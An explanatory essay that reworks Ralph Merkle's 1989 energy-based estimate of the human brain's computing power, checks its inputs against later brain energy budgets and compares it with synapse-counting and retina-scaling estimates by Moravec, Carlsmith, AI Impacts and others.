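# Merkle's 1989 estimate of the brain's computing power from its energy use

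## The 1989 article and its calculation, step by step

In 1989 the American computer scientist Ralph Merkle used the human brain's energy consumption to estimate how many operations per second it can perform. He divided the brain's power by the energy needed to move one nerve impulse one millimetre, and got about 2 × 10^15 such movements per second. He then compared this figure with two estimates he had made by other methods, and concluded that the brain's raw computing power lies between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

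In 1989, Merkle was a researcher at Xerox PARC in Palo Alto, California. The Computer History Museum credits him with helping to invent public-key cryptography, which underpins secure transactions on the internet, and dates his research on nanotechnology from 1988. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) presented the estimate to readers interested in nanotechnology. Merkle first posted the text to the newsgroup sci.nanotech on 14 June 1989, but that posting broke off just before the energy calculation, and the complete text followed on 16 June. The Foresight Institute printed it that August in its newsletter, *Foresight Update* No. 6.

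### Neurons, spikes and units

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that send and receive signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes how one neuron signals to another. When the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms (ions) flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a nerve impulse or spike, travels away from the cell body along a thin fibre, the axon, which then splits into branches. The branches meet other neurons at junctions called synapses, where an arriving spike can trigger the release of chemicals that change the receiving cell's voltage. A synapse operation here means the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

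Some axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator, with gaps about every millimetre called nodes of Ranvier. A spike in a myelinated axon jumps from one node to the next, and each node renews it. Merkle took one such jump, over one millimetre, as his basic unit and called it a "Ranvier op".

The joule is a unit of energy, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. The watt is a unit of power, equal to one joule per second. Dividing the energy available to a brain each second by the energy each operation uses gives the number of operations per second that the brain has enough energy to perform.

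Computer speeds are usually given in FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. A floating point operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. A Ranvier op is different because it moves a signal and does no arithmetic on it. Merkle himself thought that megaflops (millions of FLOP/s) did not suit the brain. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom tabulated estimates of the brain's capacity in a Future of Humanity Institute report on whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed software model of a particular brain. They converted the estimates into FLOP/s where they could, but left Merkle's in "operations per second". Comparing his number directly with a machine's FLOP/s rating assumes a conversion that he did not make.

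### Why Merkle priced the movement of signals

Merkle first mentioned the obvious unit for the brain, the synapse operation, which treats the brain as a large set of switches and counts how often they switch. He then proposed a second unit, borrowed from the design of computer chips. He observed that as logic gates become faster, smaller and cheaper, getting a signal from one gate to the next becomes a major part of the problem. Neurons have the same problem. They could compute nothing if spikes did not carry information from synapse to synapse, and a spike uses a measurable amount of energy for every millimetre it travels. So he suggested measuring the total distance that all the spikes in a brain can travel in one second.

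An estimate in this unit does not require counting the brain's parts, which was an advantage in 1989. The textbook Merkle used gave the number of neurons as anywhere between 10^10 and 10^12, so any method that multiplies by that number has a hundredfold uncertainty. The brain's total power is a single quantity, and physiologists already knew the electrical properties of nerve membrane fairly well.

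A year earlier, in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Merkle (1988) had objected that estimates of memory capacity from the number of synapses "rely on rather poor estimates of the raw hardware". He argued that the brain is highly redundant, and that having many synapses does not show that all of them add to its memory. He preferred the work of Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who had analysed experiments on how much people retain of what they read, see and hear. Landauer found that people remember about two bits per second, or somewhat over 10^9 bits in a lifetime, which is far below others' estimates from synapse counts.

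The energy method avoids only half of this complaint. It doesn't require a count of synapses, but it assigns the same energy to every spike, whether useful or redundant. Merkle's 1989 calculation therefore gives a limit on the brain's activity without showing how much of that activity is useful. I suspect that is why his conclusion refers to "raw" computational power.

### The price of one jump

To price a jump, Merkle treated the axon as a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge on two surfaces with an insulator between them. The membrane is the insulator, and the salty fluids inside and outside the axon take the place of the metal plates. When a spike passes, the membrane loses its charge and the cell then has to restore it. The energy of a capacitor depends on its capacitance C, in farads, and on the voltage V across it:

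energy = ½ × C × V²

He started with the node. Nerve membrane has a capacitance of about 1 microfarad (10^-6 farads) per square centimetre. Merkle assumed a node with an area of 30 square microns, which is 3 × 10^-7 square centimetres, so:

C of the node = 3 × 10^-7 × 10^-6 = 3 × 10^-13 farads

The internode, the insulated stretch between two nodes, is about 1,000 microns long, which is 500 times the node's length of 2 microns. But myelin holds the charges on its two sides much farther apart than bare membrane does, which lowers the capacitance per square micron by a factor of about 250. The whole internode therefore has only 500/250, or 2, times the capacitance of the node. That is 6 × 10^-13 farads, which brings the total for node and internode to 9 × 10^-13 farads.

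The voltage has two parts. The inside of a resting neuron sits at about −60 millivolts relative to the outside, which pulls positively charged sodium ions inwards. Sodium is also more concentrated outside the cell than inside, and this difference drives the ions in the same direction, with an effect equal to about 50 millivolts more. Merkle added the two and used 110 millivolts, or 0.11 volts:

energy = ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5.4 × 10^-15 joules

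He rounded this to 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump.

Two thirds of the capacitance lies under the myelin, so the factor of 250 by which myelin lowers capacitance affects the result more than the node's own capacitance does. If the factor were only 125, each jump would take two thirds more energy. The energy depends on the square of the voltage, but the voltage is less uncertain. Using 100 millivolts instead of 110 would cut the energy by about 17 per cent. The node's area affects the whole result, because Merkle derived the capacitance of the internode from it. An area of 30 square microns on a node 2 microns long implies an axon nearly 5 microns across. An axon half as thick, with the other proportions unchanged, would halve the energy per jump and double the number of jumps the brain could make with the same power.

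### From watts to operations

For the power of the brain Merkle took 25 watts from a standard textbook, *Principles of Neural Science*. A significant part of this, he reasoned, does not go into useful computation, and he rounded the figure down to 10 watts. He gave no breakdown of the other 15. The division is then:

10 joules per second ÷ 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump = 2 × 10^15 jumps per second

Each jump covers a millimetre, so all the spikes in a brain could together travel at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres, or two billion kilometres, per second. Divided evenly among 100 billion neurons, that is 20 metres of spike travel per neuron per second.

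To relate this distance to the more familiar synapse operation, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses along a signal's path. Neuroscience texts did not normally give it, so he estimated it from the speed of vision. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. A signal takes about one millisecond to cross a synapse, so it can cross at most 100 synapses, one after another, in that time. It probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little beyond. That gives one synapse per millimetre, so one Ranvier op equals about one synapse operation, and the brain's limit is roughly 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second.

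This is the weakest step in the argument, and it can be wrong in either direction. A signal could cross at most 100 synapses in the available time, and only if it took no time to travel between them. If it crossed ten, there would be one every 10 millimetres, and the figure would fall to 2 × 10^14.

Accounting for branching raises the estimate instead. Merkle followed a single path through the brain, but a spike travels down every branch of an axon, using energy and reaching synapses on each. He therefore needed the number of synapses per millimetre of the whole branching axon. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, puts the number of synapses at about 8,000 per neuron. At one synapse per millimetre, an average neuron would need eight metres of axon. If the average were one metre, each millimetre would carry eight synapses, and the same energy would be enough for 1.6 × 10^16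 synapse operations per second.

### Where the range comes from

Merkle based his final range of 10^13 to 10^16 on the energy calculation and two other estimates. He thought the energy calculation was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten, which alone would give a range of 2 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16. His other estimates were 10^16, from multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate, and 10^12 to 10^14, from scaling up the work of the retina. The final range runs from the middle of the retina estimate to the synapse estimate, so it excludes the lowest retina figure, 10^12.

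The range of 10^13 to 10^16 is closer to a record of how far the results of three methods differed than to a margin of error for the energy method. Later summaries tend to lose this distinction. The table in the Future of Humanity Institute report gives "Energy constraints on Ranvier nodes" as the assumption behind both the 2 × 10^15 and the range, and has a separate row for the retina, so a reader who knows only the table could easily misread the range.

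The three methods count different operations. The retina figure is in analogue additions, which Merkle considered more powerful than synapse operations or Ranvier ops, so he was not surprised that the brain could perform fewer of them. That is a fair explanation of the gap, but it means that "operations per second" in his conclusion has no single definition.

### What is a bound and what is an estimate

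Merkle described his figure of 2 × 10^15 Ranvier ops as both an upper bound and an estimate. In one sentence, he called it a "useful upper bound" and said it was unlikely to be off by more than an order of magnitude. The true value cannot exceed an upper bound if the premises hold, but it may lie on either side of an estimate, which is a best guess.

The two descriptions call for different inputs. Someone who wants a bound should choose every doubtful input so that any error makes the result too high, which here means the most power that the brain could spend on spikes and the least energy that a spike could cost. Someone who wants an estimate should choose the likeliest value each time. Merkle's choices compare as follows:

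| Choice | Effect on the number of operations |
|---|---|
| 10 watts in place of the full 25 | Lowers it by a factor of 2.5 |
| A relatively small node | Raises it |
| Myelinated axons only | Raises it |
| No costs beyond the charge on the membrane | Raises it |
| One synapse per millimetre | Could raise or lower it |

Merkle pointed out the three choices that raise his estimate. He said that assuming small nodes tends to overestimate the brain's computing power, that larger myelinated fibres and unmyelinated fibres use more energy, and that other factors add to the energy each spike needs. His formula also raises the estimate, because it counts only the energy stored in the membrane, ½CV², for each spike. To restore the original state, the cell has to pump the sodium back out against the full 110 millivolts, which takes CV², or twice as much energy, if the spike used all of that voltage.

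The 10 watts do not fit this pattern. Some of the brain's power goes into things other than spikes, so a deduction makes sense in an estimate. An upper bound can use 10 watts only if at least 15 of the 25 watts are shown to be unavailable for spikes, and Merkle did not try to show this. With the full 25 watts, the result is 5 × 10^15 Ranvier ops per second. The difference is small by the standards of the subject, but it is easy to miss in later accounts. Sandberg, for instance, restates the calculation with "10 Watts of usable energy" and does not mention the 25 watts from which Merkle started.

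The estimate of 5 × 10^15 Ranvier ops per second is an upper bound only if spikes across the brain use an average of at least 5 × 10^-15 joules per millimetre. Some jumps may well use less than that, as long as the average does not. If the average were a third of Merkle's energy figure, 25 watts would power about 1.5 × 10^16 Ranvier ops per second, which is above the top of his final range. He had good reasons to expect the average to be higher than his figure, since he had left out the fibres that use more energy and several other uses of energy. But his figure is for a node described as "relatively small", and a strict bound would need a measured minimum.

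None of this applies to synapse operations. To turn a limit on the distance that spikes can travel into a limit on synapse operations, one would also need to know the maximum number of synapses that a millimetre of axon can serve, and Merkle had only a rough guess at the average. His figure of 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second is therefore an estimate rather than an upper limit, even if the bound on Ranvier ops is valid.

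Thomas Donaldson, Merkle's first critic, had read the text on a cryonics mailing list. He wrote that a close look might give him reasons to doubt the figure by as much as a factor of ten, "but that is trivia", and asked what such a number signified in the first place. Merkle's reply appeared on sci.nanotech on 28 June 1989 under the subject line *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits*. He addressed the question of significance and did not dispute the factor of ten. He expected computers to overtake the brain by such large margins that an error of that size would hardly matter.

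## Checking each input against later measurements of brain energy

Merkle thought his result was unlikely to be off by more than a factor of ten, but two of his inputs are off by more than that. Carrying a spike one millimetre takes 5 to 60 times the energy he assumed, depending on the axon. And a millimetre of axon in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 175 synapses, where he guessed one. These errors nearly cancel when calculating synapse operations, so his figure of 2 × 10^15 is more accurate than the inputs he used to get it.

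### The power available for spikes

The usual figure for the human brain's power consumption is now 20 watts, lower than Merkle's 25. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, cites a median consumption of 77 milligrams of glucose per minute in young adults, equivalent to about 20 watts. Neurons cannot use all of this energy, because some is lost as heat when cells use glucose to make ATP, the molecule they split for energy. Splitting one ATP molecule yields about 25 kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is absolute temperature, or 1.07 × 10^-19 joules at body temperature. At Lennie's yield of 30 ATP per molecule of glucose, the brain has about 14 watts available.

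*Reduced Gibbs free energy supply hinders brain information processing during mental fatigue* (2026) gives a somewhat different total of 25.6 moles of ATP per day, or 19 watts. On either total, the 10 watts Merkle reached by rounding is more than half of the energy available to brain cells. The total is fairly steady, since goal-directed thinking uses only about 5 per cent more energy than rest, according to Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) in *The metabolic costs of cognition*.

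Spikes use a small part of the brain's energy. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, added up the ion flows behind each process in rat grey matter, the tissue that holds cell bodies and most synapses. In the cerebral cortex, spikes used 21 per cent of the energy spent on signalling and 16 per cent of all energy, including housekeeping such as replacing proteins. The currents that arriving signals set off in receiving neurons used 50 per cent of the signalling energy. In the cerebellum, spikes used 10 per cent of all energy.

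In an earlier budget, published in 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin attributed 47 per cent of signalling energy in the cortex to spikes. Most of the difference comes from one constant, the ratio of the sodium that enters during a spike to the minimum needed for the change in voltage. The ratio is above one because potassium starts to flow out of the axon while sodium is still flowing in, so the two currents partly cancel. The 2001 budget used a ratio of four, measured in the giant axon of the squid, but later recordings from mammalian cortical neurons gave 1.24. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review from December 2025, repeats the correction and adds that the older budgets may have underestimated the energy used to recycle material at synapses.

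Jamadar and colleagues quote figures in which spikes take about 1 per cent of white matter's energy and keeping cells at their resting voltage takes 58 per cent, even though white matter consists mainly of myelinated axons. For spikes in grey matter they quote 9 per cent, but elsewhere in the same review they repeat the 47 per cent from 2001. Other recent work also relies on existing energy budgets. In *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency*, Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues (2026) use about 16 per cent for spikes in a simulated network. In *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, Menzikov, Zaichenko and colleagues (2026) give axons roughly 18 to 40 per cent.

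Sixteen per cent of 14 watts is a little over 2 watts. That is probably too high for the whole brain, because the share is smaller in white matter and the cerebellum. Replacing Merkle's 10 watts with 2, and changing nothing else, lowers his result from 2 × 10^15 to 4 × 10^14 Ranvier ops per second.

Howarth and colleagues calculated this share of energy use by assuming that cortical neurons fire four times per second on average. Dividing the resulting power by the energy per spike therefore gives back roughly the assumed firing rate. The share describes how a rat's cortex uses energy at that rate. It can improve an estimate, but it doesn't set an independent limit.

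William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the energy differently, into communication and computation. In 2021 they reported that communication in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation, 3.5 watts compared with 0.1. They defined computation as the work a receiving neuron does to combine its inputs. Communication covered the spikes that carry signals to other neurons and the release of transmitter, the chemical that crosses the synapse. Howarth and colleagues had a narrower category for spikes and counted transmitter release as part of the energy used by synapses.

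In the Levy and Calvert audit, as Tonielli and colleagues restate it, the brain uses 17 watts, of which 3.09 watts reach the cortical grey matter as ATP. Computation takes about 3 per cent of the grey matter's share. In the rat budget, the nearest equivalent is the currents in receiving neurons, which take about 37 per cent of the total. Different definitions alone would be hard-pressed to produce a twelvefold gap, so the two budgets presumably also rest on different assumptions about synaptic currents or rates of activity. Merkle based his estimate on the energy used to move signals. That was a good choice if Levy and Calvert are right, but the rat budget suggests that moving signals takes less energy than the currents in receiving neurons.

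### The price of a millimetre

What a cell actually pays for a jump is the ATP it needs to pump the sodium back out. A protein in the membrane, the sodium-potassium pump, expels three sodium ions for each ATP molecule it splits. With Merkle's capacitance and voltage, the sum runs:

charge = 9 × 10^-13 farads × 0.11 volts ≈ 10^-13 coulombs

sodium ions = 10^-13 ÷ (1.6 × 10^-19) ≈ 6 × 10^5

ATP molecules = 6 × 10^5 ÷ 3 ≈ 2 × 10^5

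energy = 2 × 10^5 × 1.07 × 10^-19 ≈ 2.2 × 10^-14 joules

This energy per jump is four times Merkle's figure. One factor of two comes from using CV² instead of ½CV². The other comes from the pump, which uses a whole ATP molecule to push out three sodium ions, although moving them against 110 millivolts takes only about half of the molecule's energy. At this higher figure, ten watts can power about 5 × 10^14 jumps per second. Including the 24 per cent of extra sodium raises the energy per jump to 2.7 × 10^-14 joules and lowers the rate to just under 4 × 10^14 jumps per second.

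Counting sodium may underestimate the energy a spike uses. Ju, Hines and Yu (2016), in *Cable energy function of cortical axons*, derived the energy of a travelling spike from the standard equations for nerve membrane and found that the sodium count gives a figure 20 to 70 per cent too low. If it is 70 per cent too low, the true energy is more than three times the sodium estimate. Because this result comes from a model and its size depends on the shape of the axon, it is better treated as a reason to expect higher energy use than as a fixed correction.

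Merkle's calculation also uses an axon that is too large. Its nodes have an area of 30 square microns and are one millimetre apart, which fits the large fibres of peripheral nerves, which run to the muscles and skin. Myelinated axons in the rat optic nerve, which is part of the central nervous system, average about 0.77 microns across, compared with nearly 5 in Merkle's example. Their nodes are about 240 microns apart.

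A spike takes more energy per millimetre in a thinner axon, even though there is less membrane to charge, because the myelin is thinner too. Merkle assumed that myelin lowers the capacitance of each square micron of membrane by a factor of 250. Around these small axons, the sheath has only about six turns and lowers it by a factor of about 12. The capacitance of one millimetre of axon, including nodes, is about 2.1 × 10^-12 farads, more than twice his value. At 110 millivolts and with the extra sodium, a spike therefore takes 6.4 × 10^-14 joules per millimetre, so 10 watts can carry spikes a total of 1.6 × 10^14 millimetres per second.

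In the standard budgets, most of the wiring inside the cortex has no myelin. Lennie gives it an average diameter of 0.3 microns. A millimetre of such a fibre has about 940 square microns of bare membrane and a capacitance of 9.4 × 10^-12 farads, ten times that of Merkle's jump. The same calculation gives 2.9 × 10^-13 joules per millimetre. Lennie's own figure for the axon is about three times higher, because he wrote before the mammalian recordings and used the squid ratio.

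How much energy myelin would save inside the cortex is uncertain. The optic nerve dimensions imply that a myelinated millimetre of axon uses less than a quarter as much energy as a bare one. But Lennie cites a computer model of a cortical neuron with 100 millimetres of axon, in which the myelinated version used 76 per cent as much energy as the unmyelinated one.

Merkle's 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second therefore seems to hold as an upper limit on the total distance spikes travel. All three kinds of axon use more energy per millimetre than he assumed. Even if the brain used all 14 watts of its ATP on the kind that needs the least, its spikes would cover only about 5 × 10^14 millimetres per second. His simplifications made the number too high, as he had expected.

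### Synapses along a branching axon

Later measurements disagree more with Merkle's conversion from distance to synapse operations. He derived his figure of one synapse per millimetre from a single path through the brain, but the calculation needs the spacing along the whole branching axon. According to the anatomical data Lennie collected, a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 4,000 metres of axon and 7 × 10^8 synapses, which works out to 175 synapses per millimetre, or one about every 6 microns. The average neuron has 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex and makes 17,500 synapses along it.

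So the number of synapse operations per millimetre rises by a factor of 175. But these synapses are on thin, bare axons, where moving a spike one millimetre takes nearly 60 times as much energy as Merkle estimated. Ten watts can move spikes a total of 3.5 × 10^13 millimetres per second along such axons. At 175 synapses per millimetre, that gives 6 × 10^15 synapse operations per second, three times his answer. With the 2 watts that spikes probably use, the result is about 10^15, or half his answer.

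Much of the agreement is luck. It also depends on ignoring the long myelinated stretches that connect distant parts of the brain, which use energy but serve very few synapses. The calculation so far counts only the energy used to move the spike, which leaves out the larger amount used at the synapses. By Lennie's figures, a spike's arrival at a synapse uses about 80,000 ATP molecules, averaged over synapses that respond and synapses that fail to. Moving the spike along the bare axon between two neighbouring synapses uses about 15,000.

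### Pricing a whole spike

A sounder unit is the complete spike, including everything it sets off. Lennie estimated that one spike in an average neuron in the human cortex uses 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules. He scaled up the 2001 energy budget for the rat to allow for longer fibres and more synapses. Currents in the receiving neurons use 52 per cent of the total, the axon uses 33 per cent, and the spike's spread back through the neuron's own body and input fibres uses about 6 per cent. Releasing and recycling transmitter uses the rest.

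A spike uses about 2.6 × 10^-10 joules, so ten watts can power 4 × 10^10 spikes per second, or 0.4 per second for each of 100 billion neurons. If each neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, a common estimate, the brain could perform 4 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^14 synapse operations per second.

That range combines inconsistent inputs, however. Lennie's figure for the energy used per spike is high largely because each spike serves 17,500 synapses, and a neuron with 1,000 would use much less energy per spike. Using his number of synapses with his energy per spike gives 7 × 10^14. He also assumed that half of the spikes arriving at synapses release no transmitter, so counting only successful transmissions would halve the figure.

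Replacing the squid ratio with 1.24 reduces the energy per spike by about a quarter, to 1.8 × 10^9 ATP molecules, and raises the result to 9 × 10^14. Later figures support the synaptic part of the energy estimate. Jamadar and colleagues quote 1.58 × 10^9 ATP molecules per second for synaptic transmission in an excitatory neuron firing once per second, and Lennie's equivalent figure is about 1.4 × 10^9.

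Lennie did not stop at the price. He wanted to know how many spikes the human cortex can afford, and he worked down from its measured glucose consumption:

- The cortex weighs about 475 grams and makes 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules per minute.
- About half of these, 1.7 × 10^21, power the sodium-potassium pump.
- Holding neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage takes 1.3 × 10^21.
- That leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for reversing the ion flows that spikes cause.

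The remaining energy, divided among 1.9 × 10^10 cortical neurons, supports an average of 0.16 spikes per second in each, or about one every six seconds. Active neurons often fire far faster, so Lennie concluded that very few can be active at once. If a neuron must fire ten spikes in 200 milliseconds to send a strong signal, there is enough energy for one neuron in 312 to do so, provided the others stay silent.

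This method is better than taking a share from a budget because it does not assume the firing rate in advance. However, it calculates the energy for spikes by subtracting one large number from another of similar size, so small errors in either have large effects. Lennie wrote that no single uncertainty would change the sustainable rate much, but in his supplementary analysis the rate falls to 0.02 spikes per second if the pump takes 40 per cent of the energy and rises to 0.30 if it takes 60 per cent. Both rates are low enough for his argument, but the 15-fold difference between them matters when counting operations. When he set several inputs at once to values that favour more spikes, he got 0.94 spikes per second.

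Even that is well below the four spikes per second in the rat budget. Lennie estimated that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second in the human cortex would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses. That threshold would be somewhat higher if each spike used less energy, but the rat's cortex burns about three times as much glucose per gram as the human one, so there is little reason to expect its firing rate to apply to humans.

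At 0.16 spikes per second and 17,500 synapses per neuron, the human cortex performs about 5 × 10^13 synapse operations per second. Lennie's lowest and highest rates give 7 × 10^12 and 3 × 10^14. These totals leave out the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum, and the cortex accounts for only 44 per cent of the brain's energy use. Still, the spikes in this calculation use only about 0.8 watts, and this lower power explains most of the gap between 5 × 10^13 and the 7 × 10^14 operations per second that 10 watts would support.

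The table sets these results beside the original. Rows marked "new" combine published inputs in sums that the named authors did not make themselves.

| Calculation | Energy per unit | Units per second | Synapse operations per second | Whose sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-millimetre jump, 10 W | 5 × 10^-15 J | 2 × 10^15 mm | 2 × 10^15, at one per mm | Merkle |
| Same jump, paid for in ATP, 10 W | 2.2 × 10^-14 J | 5 × 10^14 mm | 5 × 10^14, at one per mm | New |
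| Myelinated axon of optic nerve size, 10 W | 6.4 × 10^-14 J | 1.6 × 10^14 mm | Very few synapses | New |
| Bare cortical axon, 10 W | 2.9 × 10^-13 J | 3.5 × 10^13 mm | 6 × 10^15, at 175 per mm | New |
| Bare cortical axon, 2 W | 2.9 × 10^-13 J | 7 × 10^12 mm | 10^15, at 175 per mm | New |
| Whole spike, 10 W | 2.6 × 10^-10 J | 4 × 10^10 spikes | 7 × 10^14, at 17,500 per spike | New |
| Sustainable rate, cortex only, about 0.8 W | 2.6 × 10^-10 J | 3 × 10^9 spikes | 5 × 10^13, at 17,500 per spike | Firing rate by Lennie, totals new |

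## Comparing the result with other ways of estimating brain computation

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports in its survey *Brain performance in FLOPS* that published estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Much of that range comes from differences over what to count. The main alternatives to Merkle's energy method count synapses, scale up from the retina, or apply a physical limit on computing with a given amount of power. Many of the results fall within a factor of about 200 of his estimate of 2 × 10^15, but some share inputs and others contain errors that cancel.

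### Counting synapses

The most common method multiplies the number of synapses in the brain by the average number of spikes each one receives per second. Merkle used 10^15 synapses and 10 spikes per second, which gives 10^16 synapse operations per second.

The case for this method is that spikes crossing synapses carry most of the brain's fast communication, and that artificial neural networks do useful work in a similar way, by multiplying each incoming signal by the strength of its connection and adding up the results. Carlsmith's low figure is one FLOP per arriving spike. His high figure of 100 covers the way a synapse's effect on the receiving cell rises and fades, with room for other complications.

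Others have used higher rates in the same formula. Nick Bostrom's version, in a message on the Extropians mailing list, multiplies 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second, which the message rounds to 10^17. It assumes half as many synapses as Merkle did and ten times the firing rate. Counting signals instead of bits gives 5 × 10^16 per second. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* multiplies 10^14 connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

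The same count appears under another name in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, from 2015. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a benchmark of how fast a computer can move information around inside itself. The computer searches a large random network of points, and its score is the number of links, or edges, it follows each second. AI Impacts treated neurons as points and synapses as links, so each spike arriving at a synapse counts as one traversal:

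1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversals per second

Like Merkle, AI Impacts wanted to measure the movement of signals, because the brain devotes a good deal of its energy and mass to axons. Spikes are also easier to count than "operations", since nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations. But the brain matches the benchmark only loosely, because a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 connections by AI Impacts' count, while a point in the benchmark's networks has about 32.

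These estimates differ mostly in their firing rates, which can be checked against the energy figures from the previous section. Lennie's 80,000 ATP molecules per arriving spike come to about 8.6 × 10^-15 joules. The last column below multiplies that energy by each estimate's number of arriving spikes, a calculation that none of the people named made. Carlsmith's row uses his ranges for synapses and firing rates.

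| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Events per second | Power needed at the synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 | 86 W |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 × 10^16 | 430 W |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 | 170 W |
| AI Impacts | 1.8–3.2 × 10^14 | 0.1–2 | 0.18–6.4 × 10^14 | 0.2–5.5 W |
| Carlsmith | 10^14–10^15 | 0.1–1 | 10^13–10^15 | 0.1–8.6 W |

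Brain cells have about 14 watts available as ATP, so the brain could not sustain the activity in the first three rows. Merkle's synapse-based estimate would fit within that power only if Lennie's figure for the energy per synaptic operation were six times too high, and even then nothing would remain for axons or for keeping cells alive. Merkle thought his energy-based estimate was slightly below his synapse-based one. But at Lennie's sustainable rate of 0.16 spikes per second, instead of 10, Merkle's 10^15 synapses would handle only 1.6 × 10^14 operations per second, well below his energy-based estimate.

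An energy estimate can rule out a high number of spikes, but it can't show how much computing each spike is worth. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. AI Impacts tried a conversion based on supercomputers, which traverse about 1.9 billion links per second for every trillion FLOP/s they can perform. If the brain had the same ratio, its traversals would correspond to 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This credits each arriving spike with around 500 FLOPs only because engineers build supercomputers with that ratio.

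Counting parts can also produce an estimate that is far too high. Carlsmith illustrated this with the V100, a graphics chip with 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times fewer.

### Scaling up from the retina

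The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, makes it possible to estimate computation from results. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain. Each reports on a small patch of the image, for example by comparing the brightness at the patch's centre with the brightness around it. Robot vision programs do similar work, so one can count the computer operations they need and scale up:

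operations per result × results per second × 10^6 fibres × (brain size ÷ retina size)

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this calculation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The figures here come from Moravec (1989), an article in *After Life* adapted from the book. He estimated 10^9 instructions per second for the retina, based partly on 100 instructions per result and ten results per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, so he chose "a compromise factor of 10,000", which gave 10^13 instructions per second for the whole brain.

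The better-known figure of 10^14 dates from 1998, when Moravec revised the estimate for chapter 3 of his next book and scaled by volume alone. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, reviewed these changes and added an earlier estimate of about 10^12, which he made in the early 1970s by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. His estimate rose tenfold twice, and the second rise came entirely from the choice of scaling factor.

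Merkle also allowed 100 operations per result, but assumed 100 results per second, which gives 10^10 operations per second for the retina. He then multiplied this by the ratio of neurons in the brain (10^10 to 10^12) to neurons in the retina (10^8), a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Estimate | Operations per result | Results per second | Retina total per second | Scaling factor | Brain total per second |
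|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 100 | 10 | 10^9 | 10,000 | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 | 10 | 10^9 | 100,000 | 10^14 |
| Merkle, 1989 | 100 | 100 | 10^10 | 100–10,000 | 10^12–10^14 |

Merkle described his result as "in good agreement" with Moravec's, but this agreement does little to confirm either estimate. In the middle of his range, Merkle's figure for the retina's computation was ten times Moravec's, and the factor he used to scale from the retina to the brain was a tenth of Moravec's, so the differences cancelled. With Moravec's 1988 factor, he would have got 10^14. Both men also used the same number of fibres and assumed 100 operations per result. Merkle got the latter figure from Tom Binford, a computer vision researcher, and he thanked both Binford and Moravec for comments on the article.

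The argument for this method is that it measures what a piece of brain accomplishes. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, a March 1998 exchange with Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and other readers, Moravec wrote that counting neural switching events was not very useful, because the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it".

Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the rest of the brain differ in tissue structure and constraints. The retina has to be a thin sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute far more. He preferred to scale by neurons, which gave him a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and concluded that Moravec's 10^14 might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. That conclusion looks like a slip, because multiplying 10^9 by his factor gives 10^12 to 10^13, so by his reasoning Moravec's figure was too large.

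Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one of twice the size, using the same materials and energy. He therefore expected it to favour computation per unit of volume over computation per neuron. He suggested that a single neuron with 10,000 synapses might match 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He conceded that the retina might not be typical of the brain. Its importance and its need to be thin and transparent could have made it denser in computation than average tissue, which would make his estimate too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't need to be transparent, which could have allowed better designs there and would make his estimate too low. Scaling by volume is sensible if cells in the retina and the rest of the brain do similar work, but neither man had a measurement that could show whether they do.

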